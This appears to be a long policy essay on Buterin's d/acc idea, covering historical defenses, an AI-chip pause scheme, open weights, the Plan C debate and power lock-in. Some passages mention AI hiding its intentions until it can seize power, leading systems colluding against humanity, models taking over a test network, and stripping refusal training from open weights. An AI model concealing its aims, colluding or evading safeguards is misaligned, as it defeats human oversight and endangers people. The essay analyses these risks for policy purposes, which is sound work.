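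A better test would describe the defense without mentioning the government that followed. It could be based on who can afford the defense and whether it also protects rulers from their own subjects, since the castle differs from most of Buterin's good examples on these points. Only a rich lord could maintain a castle, and it protected him from his own peasants as well as from rival lords. The hills of Zomia, by contrast, were available to anyone willing to live there.

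*What is d/acc*, an introduction to the idea by the company human.tech, warns that when defense is expensive, power shifts to whoever can afford it. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that expensive weapons favor despotism, while a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". His examples of democratic weapons included the rifle, which is useful for attack as well as defense. If Orwell was right, some of the political benefit that Buterin attributes to defense comes from the technology being cheap.

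### City walls and the people who stand on them

Ancient Greek city walls are the best historical case for Buterin's argument, though he does not use it. The classicist Josiah Ober argues that large investments in walls during the late classical and Hellenistic periods helped democracy spread among Greek cities and made it more stable. *Fortifications and Democracy in the Ancient Greek World* (2017) reports a correlation between walls and democracy, and models the choices of kings, ordinary citizens and urban elites as a simple game.

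An example with invented numbers shows how walls could have this effect. Suppose a king could take 100 talents of silver by conquering a city, and a siege would cost him 30 talents if the city had no walls and 80 if it did. He will accept tribute instead of attacking only if it at least matches his net gain from conquest, so he demands 70 talents if the city has no walls and 20 if it does. The walls save the city 50 talents, before the cost of building them. But they work only if enough citizens will fight on them, so the rich have a reason to share power with the poor as long as they lose less by sharing it than the walls save them.

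The castle lacks this last feature because a few paid soldiers can hold it. Similarly, Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a citadel suits monarchy and oligarchy, while level ground suits democracy. A citadel protects whoever holds the high ground from the rest of the city, whereas a wall around all of it protects rich and poor together.

Causation could also run the other way, because cities where citizens already cooperated may have been better at building walls. Brouwers, in *Ancient Greek walls, politics, and power*, discusses the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass's view that changes in earlier Greek fortifications reflected the rise of the city-state. Greek democracies also excluded women and enslaved people, and Ober writes that walls helped sustain democracy, "if not liberal democracy".

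| Defense | Who could afford or control it | Could its owner use it against people inside? | Government that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek city wall | Citizens acting together | Not easily, since citizens had to defend it | Often democracy, for male citizens |
| Castle | A rich lord | Yes | Lords who could resist kings and dominate peasants |
| Mountains | Anyone living there | Sometimes, if a local chief held the passes | Swiss cantons, Montenegrin clans, Kachin chiefs |
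| Sea | Everyone on the island | Only by controlling the ports | Parliament in Britain, shoguns in Japan |
| Berlin Wall | The state | Yes | Dictatorship |

The two questions are useful for identifying defenses that help rulers dominate people, but less useful for predicting freedom, as the varied results for mountains and the sea show. A defense that everyone can use removes one obstacle to free government, but people still have to build the courts, assemblies and habits that make it work.

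Buterin also argues that soldiers who can refuse orders limit what a dictator can do, and cites the opening of the Berlin Wall as an example. Robot soldiers would remove that limit. They would also remove the reason Greek aristocrats had to share power with the poor, since machines could guard a wall without being given a vote.

### Comparisons across countries

The most direct comparative support for Buterin comes from early modern Europe. Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) compares how several countries responded as war became much more expensive. Many had inherited parliaments, local self-government and legal rights from the Middle Ages. In Prussia and France, rulers who had to extract money and soldiers from their own populations destroyed or bypassed these institutions. England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic kept more of them because, thanks to geography,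 allies, trade or foreign money, they could mobilize less harshly. Poland kept its powerful assembly but failed to build an adequate army, and its neighbors divided up the country.

This supports the claim that a serious outside threat can destroy free institutions. But Downing compared only a handful of countries, and they already had assemblies and rights. His study is much weaker evidence that easy defense creates free institutions where none exist.

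*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), a statistical study by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, is more favorable to castles. It compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but European kings later stayed in power longer than Muslim rulers. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to feudal lords, who had their own soldiers and could force kings to bargain, so they had less need to overthrow them. Muslim rulers relied more on slave soldiers from abroad, and local elites had less power to restrain them.

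The length of a reign is only an indirect measure of limits on a king, and it doesn't measure the freedom of peasants. The result still suggests that Buterin's mechanism can work between lords and kings, one level above where he wants it to work. Lords who were hard to attack did restrain kings. The Magna Carta of 1215 came out of this kind of contest, and most of its clauses protected people who were already free, at a time when much of the English population was not.

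Modern weapons have often shifted power toward rulers. In *Jumping the Gun*, Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender (2023) argue that dictators in poor countries could import advanced weapons long before their economies could have produced them, and find that this made democratization less likely. A tank bought to deter a neighbor can also stop a revolution, so a government that becomes safer from foreign enemies may have less reason to listen to its own people. North Korea, for example, is mountainous, heavily fortified and armed with nuclear weapons, and its people are among the least free in the world.

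Easy defense can also protect armed groups from a government. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and estimated that a country about half covered by mountains had roughly twice the risk of civil war as an otherwise similar flat one. Some rebels fight for freedom, but many warlords just rule whatever territory they can hold.

These studies use terrain, the cost of war or the quality of weapons as stand-ins for easy defense, and none measures the defense multiplier itself. They support a narrower claim than Buterin's, that free government has a better chance where people are safe from invasion than where they are in constant danger of it. Whether people benefit from that safety depends heavily on how well they can also protect themselves from their rulers.

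### Fewer reasons for coercion

Buterin also argues that when people can protect themselves, governments have fewer reasons to control everyone. A more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease, and better tools for spotting scams and falsehoods give people less reason to fight over censorship.

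This route is shorter and fits d/acc's projects better, since an air purifier might make a lockdown unnecessary but will not stop an army. It also avoids the castle problem, because it concerns what a government has an excuse to do, regardless of who owns the defense. Its weakness is that governments can find new uses for coercion. Covid vaccines helped countries end lockdowns, but many governments then required vaccination for work or travel. Buterin himself blames such mandates for a lasting political backlash.

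Government powers can also outlast the danger that justified them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors, a cheap defense that makes it much harder to hijack a plane and requires nothing of passengers. Governments still went on expanding surveillance and passenger checks, some of which deal with bombs and other plots that a door can't stop. But the better defense did not make officials give up powers they already had, and voters, courts or legislatures would have had to take them back.

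## Whether defenses can be ready before very powerful AI

Better defenses can protect people, or make their governments less coercive, only after someone has built and installed them. Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from AI safety researchers who doubted there was time to build what he described. They argued that the world could do it in half a century, but that human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might come three years after that. In that case, governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, with rules that powerful people would resent.

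Installation alone can take too long. In the earlier pandemic example, clean air prevented 40% of infections and lowered R from 3 to 1.8. Suppose this requires equipment in every building, and 5% of buildings install it each year. After six years, 30% of buildings have it. If the benefit is proportional to the share of buildings equipped, clean air then prevents only 12% of infections, and R is still 2.64.

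Nobody knows whether six years is right. In January 2025 Buterin thought superintelligence might take five years or fifty. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he still claims only "medium confidence" in his views about AI, after watching it go from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A defense that takes ten years to build would be very useful if dangerous AI is twenty years away, but useless if it is five years away. The objection is therefore a good reason to pursue something else alongside d/acc, rather than to abandon it.

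### What Buterin would slow down

Buterin's answer in 2025 began with California's SB 1047, a bill he thought had regulated the wrong thing. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run cost about $6 million. Developers were also starting to use a larger share of their computing power to run models rather than train them. These changes meant that a rule based on training costs could soon have missed the models it was meant to cover.

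His first choice was legal liability, which applies to harm however someone causes it. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Computing power is a more durable target than training cost because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power for several generations of the technology.

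### A weekly signature for AI chips

Governments could try to cut computing power by ordering data centers to close. Buterin prefers to build the off switch into the chips:

1. Manufacturers put a secure module in all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices such as laptops.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a digital message that allows the hardware to keep running. At least one of the three has no military ties.
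3. The module checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The same signatures work on every device. The module could also demand proof that they have appeared on a public blockchain, so that nobody could pass them secretly to a favored user.

Because of the last step, the three bodies cannot keep one data center running without releasing signatures that would let all the others run too. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because ordinary shutdown laws tend to end up with exceptions, starting with the military.

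Requiring all three signatures makes it easier to stop the chips than to keep them going. If each body independently has a 50% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, the chance that the chips stop is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If two signatures were enough, it would be only 50%. However, requiring all three also makes needless shutdowns more likely. If each body has a 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason, such as a mistake or an attempt at blackmail, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 14% when three signatures are required and less than 1% when two are.

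Buterin argues that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. That is reasonable while a shutdown would mostly interrupt research. But once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, a shutdown over a false alarm could do serious damage, and the three bodies might hesitate to refuse even when they should.

Militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe, are the hardest case. His design makes it difficult to exempt an army that buys ordinary chips, and inspectors could check the hardware at random. But a country with its own chip factories could leave the module out of chips for its army, and few armies would let foreign inspectors into their data centers. The scheme closes a legal loophole, but armies could still get chips without the module until the countries that make advanced chips agreed to prevent it.

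Buterin contrasts this with a proposal from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of central control. If there have to be limits, he would rather they be the same for everyone.

### How much time the pause would buy

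Chips already in use have no such module. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year, every new chip contains the module, and the old chips stay in service. The old chips would make up a third of the total after one year, 11% after two, 4% after three and about 1% after four. The bodies could therefore cut computing power by 90% only after just over two years, and by 99% only after just over four. If superintelligence is six years away, governments would have to agree on the scheme very soon.

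At the same growth rate, a 90% cut would return computing power to its level about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about four years earlier. AI capabilities would be set back less, because researchers would keep their improved methods and could still run existing models on the remaining hardware.

An all-or-nothing pause in computing would also stop the machines defenders use to search for software flaws and design vaccines. The pause would be most useful for defenses delayed by labor and construction, such as putting filters in schools or replacing a hospital's old equipment.

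In *d/acc*, Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He writes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. If the supercomputer is a million times as powerful as the laptop, closing the gap in that time takes a sixteenfold improvement every year. That rate seems optimistic for training a model from scratch, but running a model someone else has trained takes far less computing power. Even if the true figure is ten years, the pause helps only if people use it to build something more lasting.

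### Tools joined to human minds

Buterin hopes people will eventually become part of the superintelligence. He describes three stages and credits the idea to others. In the first, developers build AI tools that people direct, rather than highly autonomous agents. In the second, virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and brain-computer interfaces let people and machines respond to each other more quickly. In the third, the superintelligence is a tightly coupled combination of people and machines, so there is no separate machine for people to lose control of.

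Competition makes the first stage difficult. Suppose an AI works for a minute and then waits a minute while a person checks the result and decides what to do next. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, each round drops from 120 seconds to 66, because the person still needs 60. The pair is then only 1.8 times as fast as before, while an AI that works without waiting for a person is ten times as fast. A better interface could save the time people spend reading and typing, but they would still need time to think.

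Anyone in a hurry is therefore tempted to leave the person out, and many developers already do. The OpenAI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's test network did so without human help. The timelines objection also applies to brain-computer interfaces, since implants need surgery and years of medical trials. Merging with AI might be a good long-term outcome, but it is unlikely to protect anyone in the next six years.

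### Whether defenders would have strong AI too

Buterin answered the timelines objection more directly in his 2025 response to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, an AI becomes powerful enough within a few years to transform the world economy and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the attacker's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories and solar farms by 2030, a weaker one could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

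He applied the same reasoning to manipulation. A person would not have to face a superhumanly persuasive AI alone, because a slightly weaker AI working for that person could check the stronger AI's claims.

AI could design cheaper clean-air equipment and robots could install it, which weakens the assumption that only 5% of buildings can add it each year. But building owners would still have to agree to the work and pay for it, and they might not see the need before an attack.

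"Slightly weaker" may also be too hopeful. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival six months behind would lag by as much as five years of progress at the old pace. The weaker AI would also have to serve its users, but in the ending Buterin criticizes, the leading American and Chinese systems collude against humanity. His reply works best if progress is fairly gradual and many people control capable AI that is on their side, though a world with many powerful AIs might be unstable in other ways.

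### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous AI capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that society should use this time to become more resilient. The cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, so keeping it scarce forever would require increasingly intrusive controls. Buterin makes a similar case against permanent restrictions, but Toner's concept also sets a deadline for preparing defenses.

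*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weights ones. The gap has stayed about the same for several years. If it holds, defenders have roughly six months from when a leading company first has a capability until anyone can download a model with it. The table compares that period with some of the defenses described earlier.

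| Defense | Time it might take | Ready within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a web browser and updating most copies | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Replacing the encryption at a large AI company | About six months, under Anthropic's and OpenAI's new deadline | Barely |
| Making a new mRNA vaccine | A week to produce, but much longer to test | Only if regulators accept little new evidence |
| Repairing devices whose makers no longer issue updates | Years, since owners must replace them | No |
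| Cleaning the air in most buildings | Years or decades | No |

Defenders can get more time by starting before the capability they need to defend against exists. NIST began looking for post-quantum encryption in 2016, so companies had something to switch to when AI found weaknesses in older encryption ten years later. Work on clean air is also worth starting early, since clean air helps protect against diseases nobody has identified yet.

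The buffer is shorter for people who learn about the danger late, as the public did with the encryption weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will make other unexpected discoveries, some of which could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. The encryption case supports this, because if the first model able to find the weaknesses had been free to download, thieves could have started looking for them at the same time as the people who write security updates.

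### The dispute over open weights

Open weights can shorten the buffer, but they also give more people the means to defend themselves. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Astral Codex Ten explains that users can own only open-weights models, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its servers. Supporters also argue that criminals will get such models anyway, so everyone else should have them for protection.

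Anthropic did not sign. It said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expects open models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's condition will soon rule out the best open models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not satisfy the condition for long, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

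Alexander is neutral on open weights for now, though he doubts they can last. His reasoning is mostly about politics. People hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one, which he calls the "first foreshock". He would spend political effort on preventing a danger only when acting after the foreshock would be too late.

He thinks hacking can wait because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism, though he notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects governments to ban dangerous models after the first small attack succeeds, because AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

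Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack between those two levels. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes three months and someone makes a serious attempt about once a year, the chance of at least one attempt in that period is about 89%. If each doubling takes one month, the chance falls to 53%. An attempt might also fail, or investigators might not realize that AI had helped.

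Waiting has two larger problems. First, with contagious diseases there may be no small disaster to serve as a warning, because a single release of a pathogen that spreads well can kill millions. Alexander's reasoning fits anthrax, which hardly spreads between people, much better than it fits a new influenza virus. Second, a ban would stop the next model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The model that caused the alarm would stay in circulation, along with any others released before governments acted.

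Waiting is therefore easier to justify for hacking than for biology. Developers could test each model's ability to help make contagious pathogens and routinely publish the weights of all models except those that do well. This would preserve most of the benefits of ownership, but it would work only if developers in every leading country did it.

### The case for Plan C

Alexander does not think society can wait for a warning about superintelligence, because an AI that planned to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready. Researchers might need years to learn how to prevent this through alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have.

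In the fall of 2026, Alexander wrote a post called *Against SURA* about what careful AI companies should do in the meantime. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the position that companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop developing more powerful AI even if their rivals continue, and that employees who share the concern should quit, whatever their job and however responsible their company is. This definition comes from the post, as quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

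Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander's reasoning in terms of two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which Alexander considers the best option but expects to fail. Plan C covers what happens without a pause. Alexander thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, so people should support Plan A without ruining their chances under Plan C. He argues that if the most careful companies and employees leave, the least careful ones will build superintelligence.

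Buterin describes Plan C as a sequence:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They spend their lead on making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Plan C tries to create an adaptation buffer and use it to work on alignment. The plan leaves a small group to decide when the danger point has arrived and when the AI is safe.

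*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander defends himself. His first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should give up. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

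Ben Pace replied with an analogy in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government, so a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too. He also imagines an employee whose AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more careful than a rival's.

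The two sets of analogies differ in how dangerous the careful side is. Ukraine's army is very unlikely to destroy Ukraine by defending it, whereas a careful company's superintelligence could kill everyone, including its makers. The argument for Plan C therefore depends on how much safer the careful company is and on whether joining the race makes everyone less safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose a careless company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a 30% chance. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 50%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 40%. But if the extra competition leaves both companies less time for safety and raises each one's risk by 10 percentage points, the overall risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%, the same as if the careful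 company had stayed out.

### Buterin's and Mowshowitz's objections

Buterin argues that Plan C betrays moral ideas he learned from Alexander. In an older essay, Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and he thinks Plan C fails that test. He calls it "basically the exact same thing" as the openly nationalistic plans of some American technologists, since under both, the good side would build dangerous AI before the bad side can.

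D/acc applies the same idea to technology. An air filter protects people no matter who makes it, but the safety of a lead in superintelligence depends on who holds it.

If several laboratories followed Plan C, each might regard the others as the dangerous ones. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin expects this to lead to confrontation and an arms race. He also doubts that safety promises would survive intense competition, or that rivals would cooperate once one of them had pulled ahead. The doubt about cooperation is his strongest practical objection, because Plan C's second step requires it.

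Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also lists splitting model weights, which presumably means dividing a powerful model among several holders so that none could run it alone.

Public access also creates a difficulty for Buterin, because he expects open models to reduce the closed laboratories' advantage, which gives defenders their six months. Wider access to defensive AI might make up for the lost time in computer security, where a defender can use a new model the day it comes out. It would help less with buildings and hospitals, where time matters more than access to the model. His hardware pause avoids this problem by stopping everyone at once, but it requires far more international cooperation than publishing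 weights does.

Mowshowitz criticizes Alexander on different grounds and is less hostile to Plan C. He agrees that, given the uncertainty, the world should prepare for Plan A to fail, and considers this Alexander's best point. But not every person or group has to prepare for both plans just because the world as a whole should. Some people can work inside the companies while others quit and sound the alarm.

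Mowshowitz also doubts that encouraging people to stop would hurt Plan C. He grants that extreme versions might, but tentatively expects reasonable ones to help on balance. He thinks racing uses up time that alignment researchers need, and that resignations have clearly drawn attention to the danger. In his view, anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

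### What one company can do alone

A company can also pause without promising not to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked only the weakest version of SURA. In Irving's version, a leading company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no other company pauses. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

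Irving also disputes the idea that companies would find it easier to agree in advance to pause if others do. Such a deal requires each company to interpret and act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do well. A company that stops first gives the others something definite to respond to.

A conditional pause still uses up some of the company's lead, which may be small. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C but will probably have less than a month for alignment work. That is much shorter than the six-month gap between closed and open models, because Anthropic's closest rivals are other closed laboratories. If Anthropic and those rivals paused together, they could use most of the six months. Plan C therefore depends much more on an agreement between a few competitors than on any one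 of them developing AI faster.

Anthropic has since tried a limited pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

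The estimate does not count any effect on other companies, which is the main benefit Irving hopes for, and six weeks of security work may be valuable in itself. But a delay of two or three days would not help a hospital replace its equipment or a city clean the air in its schools. They would need a delay of years that covered nearly every company able to build the most powerful models.

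## How a successful defense strategy could entrench power

If defenders got the years they need and protection became cheap almost everywhere, fewer people would die in attacks, but whoever held power at that point would also become harder to remove. A distribution of power is entrenched when it is hard to change, and locked in when it will last indefinitely. Whether d/acc would cause either depends on whose position becomes secure, against whom, and for how long.

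| Defense | Whose position becomes more secure | Against whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household air purifier | A person's | Anyone spreading an airborne disease | As long as someone replaces the filter |
| Rooftop panels and batteries | A household's or a town's | Anyone who bombs or shuts off the grid | Perhaps 25 years for the panels, less for the batteries |
| Strong encryption | Any user's, including a government's | Eavesdroppers | Until someone finds a better attack |
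| A security service that many websites need | The company that runs it | Its competitors | As long as switching is difficult |
| National missile shield | A government's | Other states | Until a rival builds enough missiles |

The concern that defensive technology could entrench power is mostly about defenses that protect a whole government or company, and about many small protections that together make attacks rarely succeed. An air purifier by itself has little effect on politics.

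### Four unequal powers

Imagine that four powers, A, B, C and D, hold 48%, 28%, 14% and 10% of the world's resources. One power can conquer another if it has more than k times the target's resources, where k is the defense multiplier.

| k | Needed to take B | Needed to take C | Needed to take D | What A can conquer with 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 14 | 10 | Any of the three |
| 3 | 84 | 42 | 30 | C and D |
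| 5 | 140 | 70 | 50 | None of them |

At k = 3, A could absorb C and D and reach 72, but it would need 84 to take B. At k = 5, all four powers survive, which is the result supporters of d/acc hope for.

The same multiplier also protects A. The other three have 52 between them, so at k = 1 they could defeat A by joining forces, but once k is above about 1.08 they no longer can. At k = 5 they would need 240, which is more than the whole world has.

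The outcome also depends on when defense becomes easy. If k rises to 5 before anyone attacks, four independent powers remain. If it rises only after A has absorbed C and D, two remain, and B would need 360 to free the people A conquered.

Even a high k doesn't freeze the map if the powers grow at different speeds. Suppose k is 5 and A outgrows the others by 2% a year. A can conquer a rival of size R after

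t = ln(5R/48) / ln(1.02)

years. That gives D about 2 years of safety, C about 19 and B about 54. These figures ignore any gains from conquest. If A adds each defeated power's resources to its own, it can take B after about 36 years.

Defense therefore protects A's near-equal for much longer than it protects the weak. Doubling k to 10 would give each of them another 35 years. D could do better without new technology by allying with C, since A would need 120 to defeat the two together and would take about 46 years to reach that.

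The model treats power as a single number and assumes the same k for everyone. A poor country that can't afford the best defenses would probably have a lower k than its rich neighbors, which would make the weak even less safe. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, because a small arsenal can deter a far larger country.

### When the leader pulls away

A steady 2% advantage is mild compared with what some people expect from AI. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead turns into a large one.

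A simple equation for such growth is x′ = x², in which the growth rate is proportional to size. Something that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t. The table compares a leader that starts at 1.1 with a follower that starts at 1.0.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
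| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader would still be only 1.1 times as large. The formula makes the leader infinitely large at about t = 0.91. Real growth would have to slow down before then, as energy, materials or ideas ran short.

Better defense delays conquest only slightly here. The leader can conquer the follower at t = 0.886 with a multiplier of 5, and at t = 0.899 with a multiplier of 10. If one unit of time is ten years, doubling the multiplier delays conquest by about six and a half weeks, compared with 35 years in the four-power example. Easy defense is therefore a good safeguard against slow divergence but not against an explosion.

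Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which somebody discovers nanotechnology or an improvement worth a hundredfold increase in computing power. If the leader made the discovery, it would go from 1.1 times as strong as its rival to 110 times as strong, and could use that advantage to find the next improvement first.

### Outgrowing the world without a war

A country might come to dominate others through economic growth, without conquering anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more labor, which produces more output. The largest economy would then grow fastest and could end up with over 99% of the world's production. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative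 and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth by much.

Trade makes this harder. When countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc, so a country with less than half of world output cannot outgrow the others if they trade among themselves. In the four-power example, A has 48 and would grow more slowly than a bloc of the other three, which have 52. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

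Davidson finds copying the most convincing obstacle to the leading AI country outgrowing everyone else. A leader has to do the difficult research, while followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or take apart its robots. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If their systems taught German workers to make better robots in German factories, many of the new machines would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could still outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely form of this effort is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

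Copying may also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AIs replace the people who know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

This is speculation, but d/acc could have the awkward effect of protecting a leading country's advantage. Secure computers would protect the leader's secrets as well as everyone else's, so followers could no longer catch up by stealing them. Strong physical defenses would help the leader withstand an attack, and local production would help it withstand an embargo. These defenses would not cause one country to outgrow the rest, but they would make it harder for the rest to intervene if one did.

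Open publication would help followers catch up, because anyone can copy a defense whose design is public. d/acc's preference for open-source work would therefore spread at least that part of the leader's knowledge. But the most valuable secrets would probably be about AI itself, and the companies that hold them have little reason to publish them.

### Keeping what the first owners had

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that easy defense could make the initial distribution of resources last indefinitely, even if no single actor pulls far ahead of the rest. Conquest has been one of the main ways political power changes hands, and it would no longer be if weak owners could hold off strong attackers.

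No defensive advantage has lasted so far. New weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches. MacAskill accepts this but thinks invention might someday run out, at a point he calls technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. If defense had the advantage then, no new weapon would reverse it. Nobody knows whether defense would have the advantage at that point, or how far away it is.

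MacAskill's main example is the settlement of space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first can keep them. A finders-keepers rule would favor whichever groups were powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favor the richest. He thinks settlement could happen soon after AI makes rapid technological progress possible, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies might use only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

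The argument applies much better to defending territory than to most d/acc projects. A vaccine protects people wherever they live and doesn't secure a claim to land. The projects closest to MacAskill's scenario are missile defenses, resilient infrastructure and secure military computers. MacAskill leaves open whether permanent defense-dominance would be good or bad, and he doesn't consider it the most likely outcome. He expects one country or alliance to get far ahead of the others.

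Someone might also impose easy defense on purpose. Buterin told 80,000 Hours about an idea from AI safety circles called a pivotal act, in which a superintelligent AI does one thing to make the world favor defense and then shuts itself down. It might carry out the whole d/acc program and destroy every factory that makes advanced chips. Most of the world would stay as it was, including national borders and who owns what. But whoever controlled the AI would choose when it acted, and the four-power example shows how much could depend on the timing.

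### Institutions that preserve themselves

A secure border keeps outsiders from changing a government, but the government can still change itself. For that reason, the most detailed work on lock-in is mainly about what happens inside institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, but far fewer outcomes are likely afterward. The feature may keep changing, as long as the range of forms it could end up in has narrowed.

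They argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would let people build institutions that last far longer than any in history. MacAskill summarizes how a dominant government could do this:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over the machines that police and defend the country.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
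4. It regularly starts up the original version to check that the AIs now in charge have not drifted from their purpose.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years or longer. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. The institution therefore needs protection from outsiders, and easy defense is one way to provide it.

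MacAskill extends the idea to a single country, which could lock in its own constitution without ruling the world. The lock-in would last only if the country came to dominate the others or kept its share of global power. Easy defense would make it more feasible to keep that share, including for a small dictatorship that larger neighbors might otherwise overthrow. A world of many secure states could therefore be diverse overall while the people in each state had no prospect of change.

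Leaders can start working towards permanent lock-in before the technology for it exists. If they are secure for 10 years, they can use the time to secure another 20, and then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In a hypothetical example, a government with a constant 20% chance of losing power each decade has about an 11% chance of lasting a century. If it instead uses each decade to halve the risk in the next, it has about a 65% chance of never losing power.

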